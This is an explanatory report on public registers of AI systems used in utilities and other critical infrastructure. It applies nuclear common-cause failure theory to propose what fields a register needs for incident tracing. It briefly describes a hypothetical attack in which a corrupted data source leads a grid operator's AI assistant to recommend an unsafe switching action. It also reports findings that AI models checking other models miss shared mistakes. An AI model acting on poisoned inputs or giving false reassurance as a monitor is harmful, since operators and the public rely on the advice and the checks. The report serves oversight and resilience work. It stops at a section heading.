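# What registers of deployed AI systems reveal to overseers during incidents

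## What a register of AI systems is and what overseers ask of it

A register of AI systems is a structured list, kept by or for a public authority, of the AI systems in use and the organisations responsible for them. Governments already keep such lists for chemicals and medical devices. Australia also has a Register of Critical Infrastructure Assets, and the Department of Home Affairs' *Registering a Critical Infrastructure Asset* (2025) is the official guide to it. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define critical infrastructure as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. Their examples include energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance.

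New York State recently started a list of AI systems from nothing. On 17 September 2026 its Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, ordered 12 electric, gas and water companies to report every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. According to *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), an account by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber that quotes the order, each company had to describe the AI system, its purpose and the level of human oversight, and file the policies governing its AI use. Dennis Dibari, who presented the order for the regulator's staff, called it "step zero". The text of the order covers only the two filings due on 16 November, although the Commission's chair announced twice-yearly reporting and press reports such as The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) described it as a duty.

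The AI uses at issue are fairly ordinary. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight US and foreign partner agencies, covers AI in the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It notes that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads, and that equipment vendors now build in models that predict how the frequency of a power grid will behave. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reported New York regulators' concern that more AI in the management of utilities creates new risks for critical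 infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, contrast an AI failure at a bank, which may mean a needless fraud alert, with one in a utility's control system, which may mean no power or water.

### How a register differs from other records

Incident databases record events. The AI Incident Database takes public submissions of alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems, and the OECD runs a monitor that gathers cases from news media. These databases are useful for studying patterns, but they include a system only after someone reports a harm or near harm involving it. A register also includes systems that are working normally, which an overseer may still be able to protect in an emergency.

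An operator's internal inventory is closer to a register, since its entries are systems. *AI Trust OS* (2026) sets out a design for a company registry that records each system's model type, the environment it runs in, its risk tier, its accountable owner, the controls on it, its history of security tests and how the company discovered it. Unlike a register, an inventory covers only one company, and outsiders have no right to see it unless the law grants one. An authority can build a register from many such inventories, as New York has begun to do.

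A system log records what one system did, moment by moment. CISA advises operators of predictive-maintenance AI to log timestamps, inputs and outputs, and to give the AI an identity in the logs distinct from those of people and other machines. An investigator can learn from a log that a particular component made a bad recommendation at a particular minute, but not which other companies run the same component. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governance arrangements by tier, accordingly has separate criteria for a registration scheme, for duties to retain logs and for records of anomalous behaviour.

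### Providers, deployers and overseers

The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the EU's AI Act. In *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation, such as a water company or a grid operator, that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. One organisation can be both, because "putting into service" includes building a system for one's own use.

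Many products are built on another company's base model, a general-purpose AI model to which developers add instructions, data and software. For example, a vendor may be the provider of a control-room assistant but rent the model inside it from a much larger AI company. The utility that buys the assistant then has a contract with the vendor but may have no dealings with the company whose model produces the answers.

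An overseer is a public body that must act in an incident. Infrastructure usually has several. A sector regulator, such as the New York Commission, supervises the operator and the service. A market surveillance authority polices products, which in the EU include AI systems. Cyber agencies such as CISA deal with attacks and vulnerabilities, and financial supervisors such as the Bank of England oversee banks and payments. Canada's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act*, whose provisions are not yet in force, assigns each class of operator an "appropriate regulator". By contrast, Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a single cyber incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. If water companies and banks used the same faulty product, different overseers would be responsible from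 the start.

What an overseer hears about also depends on legal categories, and one of them, "safety component", has just changed. The EU uses this category to decide which AI systems count as high-risk, and its registration rules build on that classification. The EU's definition covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the first part to components that the provider intends to prevent or mitigate such risks, and excluded systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or user assistance. The second part remains in the amended text, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A maker would probably describe an outage-forecasting tool as optimisation, so its status would depend on whether its failure endangers people or property.

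### An incident from start to finish

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe a hypothetical incident. A company that runs a high-voltage grid uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support operational decisions. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it. Neighbouring systems come under stress, and other tools reuse the same bad information.

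An incident must first be detected, and its symptoms may not point to AI. Staff may see odd protection settings, or a neighbouring network may report strain. Automated monitoring catches only some of these signs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It also notes that the signals are scattered among partner companies, cloud hosts and downstream developers, so no single party sees them all.

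The operator then makes a first assessment of whether the event is genuine, how severe it is and whom to notify. The EU AI Act sets a reporting deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. A report written that fast will often describe symptoms but contain little about causes.

Tracing means establishing which product, version and supplier were involved. Sidhu and colleagues compare what three bodies would ask incident reporters to provide. The European Commission's template has fields for the system's number in the EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes much fuller technical documentation.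 The OECD puts more weight on the setting, including whether several systems were interacting. Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to disagreement about what incident reports are for. A register bears on that disagreement because a system's number is enough for a first report if an overseer can use it to look up a good register entry, but is close to worthless otherwise.

Containment means stopping the harm. In EU law, recall covers taking a system out of service or disabling it where deployers already have it, and withdrawal keeps it from reaching new deployers. Either can cause harm if other functions rely on the system. CISA therefore tells operators to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of AI in regulated firms, warns that such a fallback may be documented but unusable because the staff who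 knew the manual process have left or lost the skill.

Next the overseer has to warn others who run the same product or draw on the same corrupted source. The last step is to review what happened and why. For that, investigators need evidence preserved at the time: logs, changes to the system's permissions, modifications since deployment, and the approvals behind them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) has a similar list of what institutions must be able to do once systems are in use, including observing them, preserving evidence, notifying those affected, and altering or withdrawing the systems.

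Real incidents will not always follow this order. A control room may well switch off a suspect tool hours or days before anyone traces the fault, and an overseer may have to warn other operators based on a guess.

### The three questions

For an overseer, most of this work comes down to three questions.

Incident tracing means working back from a harmful event to the exact system, version and supplier. In the grid example, the overseer needs to know the vendor's product and version, the base model it was using on the day of the incident, and the source that the attacker corrupted, because each has a different owner who can fix it.

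Overseers ask what depends on each system. Dependency mapping records which services rely on which systems, and which systems rely on which models, hosts and suppliers. CISA advises operators to do this on a smaller scale by taking inventory of their AI components and of the other components that rely on them. Dependence can also be circular. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications while the operators of those services come to need AI, so a power cut could in principle disable a tool that the power company uses to recover from it.

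*Who else is exposed?* The exposed population is every system that a given cause could have affected, including those that have not failed. An operator cannot identify these systems from its own records. Shelby makes this point about finance, where many firms build on the same few models and so share a dependency that none of them can see from its own position. A provider knows its customers and can warn them without a public list, which will often be the fastest route. But this works only if the provider recognises the fault and is willing to disclose it, and the developer of a base model may know only the vendors who rent it, not the utilities those vendors serve.

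New York's order, a first attempt, falls short of answering the third question. The Commission listed the system, its purpose and the level of human oversight, but not the supplier or base model. Whether the regulator could find every utility whose tools use the same model therefore depends on how much detail each company chose to give.

### What AI changes

A list of electrical transformers can stay accurate for years, but an AI product that relies on a hosted base model can change overnight. The model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, and the developer can replace or adjust it without any action by the deployer. Shelby observes that the version behind such a service may change without notice and that firms have a much harder time monitoring a model they reach only through an external interface. Ampyx Cyber points out that an inventory filed in New York in November can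 be correct that day and miss what the system does a month later. According to CISA, the layers of industrial systems closest to physical equipment typically use predictive models, while large language models mostly sit in business networks. The problem is therefore uneven, since a small model stored on a controller is less likely to change unnoticed than a language-model assistant in the cloud.

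AI can also fail without stopping. In what Shelby calls silent degradation, a model keeps returning answers on time and in the expected format, but the answers become progressively less correct. The cause may be a change to the underlying model or a drift in the data it receives. In his example, a firm enters a new market and the applicants its credit model assesses gradually change. The decisions get worse while every availability measure stays normal. The equivalent at a utility would be an outage model fitted to a network whose layout has since changed, and CISA warns that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. Shelby relies on reasoning and stylised examples, without counts of actual failures, and he acknowledges that engineers of distributed computer systems have long known a similar problem as "grey failure". Even so, silent degradation would be hard for an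 overseer to investigate because there is no moment of breakdown from which to start tracing. A service that is slightly wrong for months may also never amount to the "serious and irreversible disruption" that triggers a report under EU law. Re-running the same query may not help either, since identical inputs can produce different outputs.

Organisations also use AI that nobody has listed. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, which may need an internet connection to work. Shelby finds that firms' maps of their dependencies are often incomplete because AI arrives inside a purchased product, or a project team adds it to a workflow, at a finer level than the firm catalogues its services. CISA advises operators to use contracts to make vendors explain what AI their products contain, supply a bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a product's components) and disclose where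 the models are hosted. The guidance is voluntary, and a small water company may lack the bargaining power to insist. Thapa and colleagues use the term shadow AI for the unapproved or undocumented use of AI tools by an organisation's own staff, for instance when an engineer pastes a fault description into a public chatbot. Vendor disclosure would not cover this use, which only the operator is in a position to find.

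## What reliability theory says a register must record

To trace a fault, an overseer needs names and versions. To see what depends on a system, it needs the links between entries. To find who else is exposed, it needs entries for systems that are still working, detailed enough to show what they share with the ones that failed. Reliability engineers have studied dependencies and shared causes of failure for decades. Much of their evidence comes from nuclear power, where several countries have pooled records of failures with a shared cause since the 1990s.

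### Dependencies as a graph

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI industry as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links. The nodes are organisations, and many of the links run from a supplier to its customer. An organisation's descendants are all those downstream of it, whether linked directly or through intermediaries. Products and services can be mapped the same way, so an overseer can find what might stop if a base model stops by listing the model's descendants.

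Suppose a water company uses a scheduling product to send out its repair crews. The product's vendor rents a base model, and the model's developer runs it in a cloud company's data centre. A register for this case must store four kinds of link: from the service to the product, from the product to the base model, from the model (or the product) to its host, and from each of these to the organisation that supplies it. An overseer who hears that the data centre has lost power can then trace these links to the repair crews, whose managers may never have heard of the data centre. Without the link between product and base model, nobody could connect the water company's list of products to the data centre's list of tenants, even if both lists were correct.

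The supplier links help with a different kind of event. If criminals hack a vendor, or it goes bankrupt, all its products are in doubt, whichever models they use.

Each entry needs only its immediate links, since a computer can join them into longer chains. Each party can therefore report just the links it knows. The water company can report the product behind each service, the vendor can report the base model, and the model's developer can report the host.

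Links also differ in kind. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) proposes a record of everything that went into a base model, in which each link can carry a type, a date and supporting evidence. It separates static links, where the developer used a source once, from dynamic links, where a product relies on the source in real time. An outage spreads only through dynamic links, but a defect can spread through both. For example, the initial version of Anthropic's Claude 4 repeated fabrications by Claude 3, because its developers had inadvertently trained it on the older model's output. Switching off Claude 3 would not have stopped Claude 4 or removed the error from it.

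It is hard to say how far upstream a register should go. Hong and colleagues mapped 15 families of models by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps from the finished model. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the licence. Yet some of OLMo 3's training questions came from a dataset that had taken them from another, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. In 14 of the 15 maps, some sources were unnamed because the developers had not disclosed them.

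No overseer could reasonably ask a water company for a record like that, but the maps suggest an arrangement that would take less work. Hong and colleagues stop tracing when a line reaches another base model and refer to that model's own map. A register of infrastructure systems could likewise store the base model's identifier and leave its ancestry to a separate record. The developer would keep that record, and the overseer would consult it when it suspects an inherited defect.

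Public sources can give an overseer some of these links, but not enough to replace a register. Cen and colleagues ran an automated search of news articles, press releases and company blogs, which produced a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. When they checked a random sample of 50 entries, 45 matched the source in every field, four had sources that they could no longer check, and one had a wrong status. The method is therefore fairly accurate about what it finds, but it misses private contracts, which do not appear in public documents. Its coverage is also densest around the 36 large model developers with which the search began, and it would rarely pick up something like a small utility's purchase of a scheduling tool.

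Organisation names were also ambiguous. The search returned 15,406 different names, which matching and filtering reduced to about 9,700 organisations. Some ambiguity has no right answer, since some users will want to treat Google DeepMind and Google as one organisation and others will not. A register can avoid most of these problems if it gives every organisation and product a unique identifier when first listed and links those identifiers instead of names.

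### Criticality and substitutes

A list of descendants shows what might stop, but whether each item stops depends on how it relies on the one above it. The 2007 edition of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* distinguishes several kinds of functional dependence. A pump cannot run without electricity, but it will run again once the power returns. A valve that fails to open can wreck the pump it feeds, and repairing the valve will not fix the pump. Some components, such as backups, matter only when another has failed.

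AI systems in infrastructure could show all of these patterns. A tool that only gives advice is like the pump without power and will resume when its base model does. A tool that can change settings on other equipment may leave wrong settings behind after it is switched off. A register is therefore more useful if it records what each system can change as well as what it relies on.

Shelby sorts AI dependencies by how much their loss would matter, using two axes, criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how much the AI component contributes to an important service and how badly its failure would damage that service. Substitutability has three classes. A component is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is *degradable* if the service could go back to a reduced or non-AI process and stay within its tolerance for disruption.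 It is *irreducible* if there is no workable fallback.

Tier 1 holds critical components without a fallback. Shelby calls this tier the danger zone, and it needs exit planning and the board's attention. Tier 2 holds critical components with a fallback, and the main task there is to rehearse using it. Tier 3 holds low-criticality components without a fallback, which firms should watch in case the service becomes more important. Tier 4 holds low-criticality components with a fallback, which need little beyond ordinary monitoring.

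In one of his examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The model is in Tier 2 if the bank keeps the old rules in working order and in Tier 1 if it retires them. A tier therefore describes how one operator uses a product, and the same product may be in Tier 1 at one utility and Tier 4 at another. In a graph, the tier belongs on the link between service and product, and only the deployer can supply it.

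The tiers have weaknesses as data for an overseer. Shelby concedes that the sorting is qualitative, and operators would be grading themselves. Two utilities with the same arrangement could easily choose different tiers, and one that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to choose the lower-risk one. An overseer comparing many operators would probably do better with the facts behind the tier: which service the product supports, what the fallback is, and when staff last used it to run the service. The date matters because, as Shelby warns, a documented fallback may no longer work.

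Assigning a tier to each use separately can also hide a larger dependence on one provider. Shelby describes a provider whose model supports a customer assistant, some internal tools and a document reader. Each use may be minor, but losing the provider would disrupt all of them at once. A firm can add up its own uses, but an overseer would have to add up the uses across a whole sector.

### Failures with a shared cause

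Systems can also fail together when neither relies on the other. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual sets four conditions for it. Two or more components must fail or be in a condition that would make them fail when needed. The failures must happen close enough together in time to make it uncertain whether the system can do its task. They must have a single shared cause and a mechanism that connects them, and they must lie within the boundary the analysts drew around the component. The manual describes "common-mode failure" as an older and less precise term for the same events, because it refers to the symptom (several things failing) and leaves out the cause.

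Engineers try to distinguish common-cause failures from the dependencies in a graph. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, explain the difference for digital control equipment in nuclear plants. If the failure of one digital controller disables several pumps, analysts should model the link explicitly. A common-cause failure in the strict sense occurs when two redundant copies of the software fail at the same time for the same reason. The same distinction applies to AI. A cloud outage that takes down every product built on one base model is a dependency. But two utilities might run their tools on separate servers and still see both misread the same unusual sensor pattern, because both tools derive from one model. With no outage and no link between the utilities, the overseer has to notice what their tools have in common.

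Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. It advises analysts to find coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, installation staff, procedures or location. In one example, rising humidity makes every gas detector in a room more likely to fail, but the failures may come a long time apart. An overseer that looked only for simultaneous reports would miss such a cause.

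The Commission's manual groups coupling factors into five classes (quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment) and illustrates them with real events. Two diesel generators failed because the same manufacturing process had made their roll pins brittle. Two pumps gave too little flow because an error in the operating procedure had led staff to set the speed controls wrongly. At another plant, three of four water pumps wore out because they drew in seawater containing abrasive particles. For AI products, the equivalents might be a flaw in a base model, a faulty configuration that one contractor installs for many clients, or a corrupted data source. Analysts of nuclear control software likewise have to identify coupling attributes specific to software, according to *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022).

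*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) examines whether one AI system can independently check another. It lists the shared components that would make both fail together: the family and version of the base model, the data used to adjust it, the tools and connectors, the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and the host. Two systems can share some of these without sharing others. For example, a device on a pump may run a compressed version of a model that another company calls over the internet, so the two systems share a model family but not a host. Two vendors may also use the same connector with different models.

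Ghanem and Al-Bander also adopt the rule that unknown dependence should not be treated as independence. In a register, an operator that does not know its base model should therefore enter "unknown", and the overseer should treat that operator as possibly exposed until it learns otherwise.

A list of shared components won't explain every joint failure. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, and the later explanation was that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Two unrelated AI models might likewise both misjudge a storm unlike any in their data. No register field would predict that, but an overseer could see in the register that the affected operators use different models, and look for a cause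 in the storm.

### The beta factor

The simplest measure of shared failure is the beta factor, which Karl Fleming introduced. It is the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from shared causes affecting the whole group, rather than from causes affecting that component alone. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) notes that the beta factor is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

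If two monitors each miss the same fault at a pumping station 1% of the time and fail independently, both miss it 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. If a tenth of each monitor's failures instead come from a shared cause (a beta of 0.1), that cause alone makes both miss the fault 0.1% of the time. Their remaining failures, 0.9% for each monitor, coincide by chance about 0.008% of the time. In total, both monitors miss the fault about 0.108% of the time, more than ten times as often as if they failed independently.

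Adding more monitors of the same kind helps very little. Three monitors would all fail together once in a million cases if their failures were independent, but with a beta of 0.1 they would still do so about once in a thousand. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a similar warning about layered AI safety methods. If each layer fails 1% of the time, five layers would all fail only once in ten billion cases, provided their failures are independent. With a beta of 0.1, they would again all fail about once in a thousand.

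Beta is usually an estimate. Rausand describes a checklist in IEC 61508 of about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation, different technology and staff training. The answers give a beta of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units in a safety system, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements, the devices that carry out the safety action. Nobody has a comparable checklist for AI products in utilities, although researchers have begun to measure how often different models make the same mistakes. In their calculations, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a beta of 90% for a checker from the same model family as the system it checks.

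A known limitation of the model is its assumption that a shared cause disables either one component or all of them, whereas a flaw in a base model might affect four products out of 24. Its successors, such as the alpha-factor model, estimate how often exactly two, three or more components fail together. Ma and colleagues estimate these figures separately for different causes and find that they differ considerably. In the starting estimates, failures with environmental causes spread to other components two to three times as readily as failures in general, and faults internal to a component spread about half as readily. An overseer who knows the type of cause therefore has some idea of how widely to warn.

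All these models need two counts that incident reports rarely provide: how many components failed alone and how many similar components were in use. Without the first count, an analyst cannot tell whether a tenth or nine-tenths of failures are shared.

### What the nuclear industry records

Shared failures in nuclear plants are so rare that one country often has too few of them to make estimates. Several countries therefore started the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) in 1994, and it has run under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency since 1997. According to Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, the participating countries operate 202 reactor units, about 48% of the world's total. They share data under rules that reward complete contributions.

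ICDE keeps separate records for populations and events. A population record describes a group of similar components that do the same job at one plant, such as the parallel pumps in a cooling system, whether or not any have failed. An event record describes one shared failure and includes the identifier of the group where it happened. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE General Coding Guidelines* (2004) set out the fields.

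The population record lists the plant, system, component type, manufacturer, and number of components in the group, along with how often and in what pattern staff test them. A statistical section adds the dates observation began and ended and the number of failures that affected only one component. Analysts may add the hours of operation or the number of times the equipment had to work.

The event record gives the date staff found each fault, how they found it, and how long it may have gone unnoticed. It also gives the root cause, the coupling factor, the analyst's confidence that the cause was shared, and the corrective action. A code for each exposed component shows whether it had failed completely, was degraded, had an incipient fault or was working. If a wiring error disabled two of three pumps, the record shows two failures and one working pump.

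The main lesson for a register of AI systems is to include systems that have not failed. The ICDE guidelines distinguish the observed population, which the database was already following, from the exposed population, the components that a particular cause reached. Analysts can establish the exposed population only after an event, starting from the observed one. A register of AI systems would supply the observed population. The 2004 guidelines do allow analysts to work without a predefined population for motor-operated valves, defining the group event by event for practical reasons. That may be tolerable for statistics that appear years later, but an overseer in an incident would have to find the other users while the harm continued.

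Chatri and colleagues report 2,197 events over 209,430 group-years (one group observed for one year), or about one event per group per century. Every component in the group failed in 173 of the events, and at least two but not all failed in another 267. In the remaining 1,757, about 80%, at most one component had failed completely and the others were degraded or showed early signs of trouble. A database that accepted only complete breakdowns would have left out most of these events.

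Digital control equipment accounts for only ten events, five of them complete failures, in 59 group-years. The apparent rate is much higher than for the database as a whole, but the collection is new and the numbers are too small for a reliable comparison. Chatri and colleagues intend to draw only qualitative lessons from these events. Digital control equipment is the category closest to AI software, so ICDE strongly supports a way of keeping records but provides very little information about how often AI systems fail together.

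Its most useful finding for the choice of fields is that human actions in design or operation were the dominant causes of complete failures, while manufacturing defects mattered less. Chatri and colleagues point out that all the components in a group usually follow the same procedure, often carried out by the same staff. An AI register that recorded only the base model could therefore miss a contractor who had made the same mistake at a dozen utilities.

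The two kinds of record also change at different rates. Under the guidelines, analysts write the description of a group once and rarely change it, but they update the observation dates and the count of isolated failures in each round of data collection. An AI register would also need updating whenever a hosted model's version changes, which can happen at any time.

ICDE's figures are not fully comparable because countries differ on whether minor faults are reportable, although each participant must formally state that its data are complete. A new component type usually takes 18 months to two years to reach the first exchange of data, and another two to four years to reach a published report. Shared failures are also becoming rarer, which is good for safety but makes estimates harder. In a separate American database, Ma and colleagues count 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020.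 Operators of AI systems may face the same shortage of events from the start, and would then have to compare each report carefully with the population it came from.

### An invented case: 60 operators and four faults

Suppose a register covers 60 water and power operators, 24 of which run products built on the same base model. Four operators report that an AI tool has given them wrong recommendations, and all four are among the 24.

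If the base model had nothing to do with the faults and every operator was equally likely to report one, the chance that all four reports came from the 24 operators using that model would be 2.2%. That is the 10,626 ways to choose four operators from the 24, divided by the 487,635 ways to choose four from all 60. If two more reports arrive and also come from the 24, the chance falls to 0.27%.

How strong the 2.2% is as evidence depends on how the overseer found the pattern. An overseer who compares the four reports on ten unrelated fields, each of which happens to put 24 operators in one group, will find at least one coincidence of this size about one time in five. If there are six reports and all six fall in the same group, the chance of such a coincidence is under 3%. A sensible overseer would decide beforehand which fields are plausible causes and test a suspicion on later reports. The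 assumption that all operators are equally likely to report may also be wrong. If large utilities monitor their tools better and also tend to buy from the same vendors, the pattern may reflect their diligence. Asking all 60 operators whether they have looked for the fault would help to settle this.

The overseer can act before it is certain. Asking the other 20 users of the model to check their recent recommendations takes little effort, and 2.2% is ample reason to ask. Ordering them to switch the tools off could itself cause harm, so that would require stronger evidence.

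The value of each field becomes clearer when it is missing.

An overseer with only incident reports knows that all four faulty tools use the model, but not how common the model is. If 57 of the 60 operators had been using it, all four faulty tools would use it by chance 81% of the time, which would be almost no evidence that the model was at fault. To tell whether the model is common or rare, the overseer also needs entries for operators without faults.

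Suppose next that the register lists products but not base models. The 24 operators might use three vendors' products, with ten, eight and six customers. Two of the faults are in the first product and one is in each of the others, so the overseer sees three apparently separate problems. If it warns the first vendor's customers, it reaches eight more operators but misses 12 others that rely on the same model.

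Versions and dates narrow the search. Suppose nine of the 24 operators had received a new version of the model a week earlier, and all four faults are among those nine. If the version were irrelevant, this would happen about 1.2% of the time, so the overseer can concentrate on the other five operators with the new version and worry less about the 15 on the old one. But a register that shows only the current version would mislead the overseer if the developer had since moved everyone to the new version or withdrawn it. The register therefore needs the dates on which each operator started and stopped using each version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly says that investigators need the exact model and system version to group incidents from one system, and that developers should keep a log of changes for every new version.

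If a register omits the host or contractor, investigators may identify the wrong cause. If one cloud region serves all four operators, the fault may lie in the region. If one contractor installed all four tools, it may lie in a setting. When all 24 operators share the model, the host and the contractor, the register lists the possible causes but can't distinguish between them, so investigators need logs and tests.

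Blank entries matter too. Suppose five of the other 36 operators do not know which base model their product uses. If all five used the suspect one, the number of users would rise to 29 and the chance of the original coincidence from 2.2% to 4.9%. More urgently, the overseer should warn these five as well, so it has 25 operators to warn instead of 20. If the register lacks current contacts, the overseer cannot reach them quickly, and if it does not show which services the tools support, the overseer cannot decide whom to call first.

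The register also needs a code for the tools of the 20 operators without a reported fault. ICDE's default code is "working", which suits a pump that staff test on a schedule. AI tools can degrade silently, so "not checked" would be a safer default for a tool that nobody has examined. The operator's reply would then change the code to working, degraded or failed.

All of this assumes that the overseer can match an incident report to a register entry. Sidhu and colleagues' draft incident form has fields for each model's name, version and release date, how the operator deployed it, and how it interacted with other systems. A utility that knows only the vendor's product name could not fill in the model's details, so the register has to link that product to a base model and version.

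### Candidate fields

The table lists the fields that follow from the theory and the example. The update times are based on a judgement about how fast each fact changes. Several fields should accept "unknown" as an answer distinct from a blank. Reliability theory does not cover what the fields would cost operators or how faithfully operators would complete them.

| Candidate field | Question it helps an overseer with | When to update it |
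|---|---|---|
| Unique identifiers for the system, the product and each organisation | All three, by matching incident reports to entries | Assigned once and never reused |
| Deployer and emergency contact | Who else is exposed, and how to reach them | On any change, with a yearly check |
| Provider of the product | Which supplier can investigate or fix the fault | On any change |
| Product version, with start and end dates | Which exact system failed, and who else ran it that day | At each release |
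| Base model and version, with start and end dates | Which model was in use, and who else relies on it | At each change, ideally through an automatic notice from the provider |
| Host and region | What stops in an outage; whether the host explains the faults | On any change |
| Outside data sources, connectors and filters | Who else draws on a corrupted or faulty component | On any change |
| Installer or maintenance contractor | Who else may have the same human error | On any change |
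| Service supported | What stops if the system stops, and whom to call first | When the use changes, with a yearly check |
| Fallback and date of last rehearsal | Whether the service can continue without the system | After each rehearsal |
| What the system can change or control | What damage may remain after shutdown | When permissions change |
| Dates on which use began and ended | Who was exposed at the time of the fault | Once at each end |
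| Number of isolated faults | What share of failures have a common cause | Yearly |
| Condition: not checked, working, degraded or failed | Which exposed systems need help | During an incident, as operators reply |

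## Experiments on whether AI systems fail together

Several fields in that table are based on the assumption that systems with a common base model, developer or data source tend to fail together. Researchers can test this. If two models from one developer make the same mistakes far more often than two models from different developers, an overseer can learn a lot from the developer's name about who else is exposed. If the difference is small, an overseer who relies on the name will warn too few operators.

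Researchers call the tendency of models with shared components to fail on the same inputs "algorithmic monoculture". Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically how shared training data can cause it. If one case in a thousand is of a rare kind, and several companies train their models on the same 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that the examples include no rare case. All the models might then get the rare cases wrong while scoring well overall. Training another model on the same examples would not help, but with five times as many examples, the chance of including no rare case falls below 1%. The proof concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, so it can't be used to estimate how often commercial AI products fail this way. For a power grid, the rare case might be a combination of faults that public documents seldom describe.

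### Shared mistakes in exams

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers compared each pair only on the questions both got wrong.

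Each Helm question has three wrong options, so when two models are both wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and human students would probably cluster on them too. Comparisons between pairs are more informative, since every pair faced the same questions.

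On Hugging Face, after allowing for other differences, two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture matched 7.6 points more often. Models of similar size also made more similar mistakes. On Helm the same-company effect was only 2.2 points, and on a third task, rating job applicants' résumés, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. According to the fitted equation, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 13 points more often than an average pair, even if they come from different companies.

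Kim and colleagues could not test architecture on Helm because the developers of many of its models do not disclose it. Other relationships between models may also be undisclosed. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. An overseer who saw this overlap would have good reason to ask the providers about it, though it doesn't prove that one model derives from the other.

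Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. The more capable the models, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

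They also had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. An overseer who asks one AI model to check another's suspect output could therefore get false reassurance. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and do not claim to know what causes it.

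### Forecasts by three companies' models

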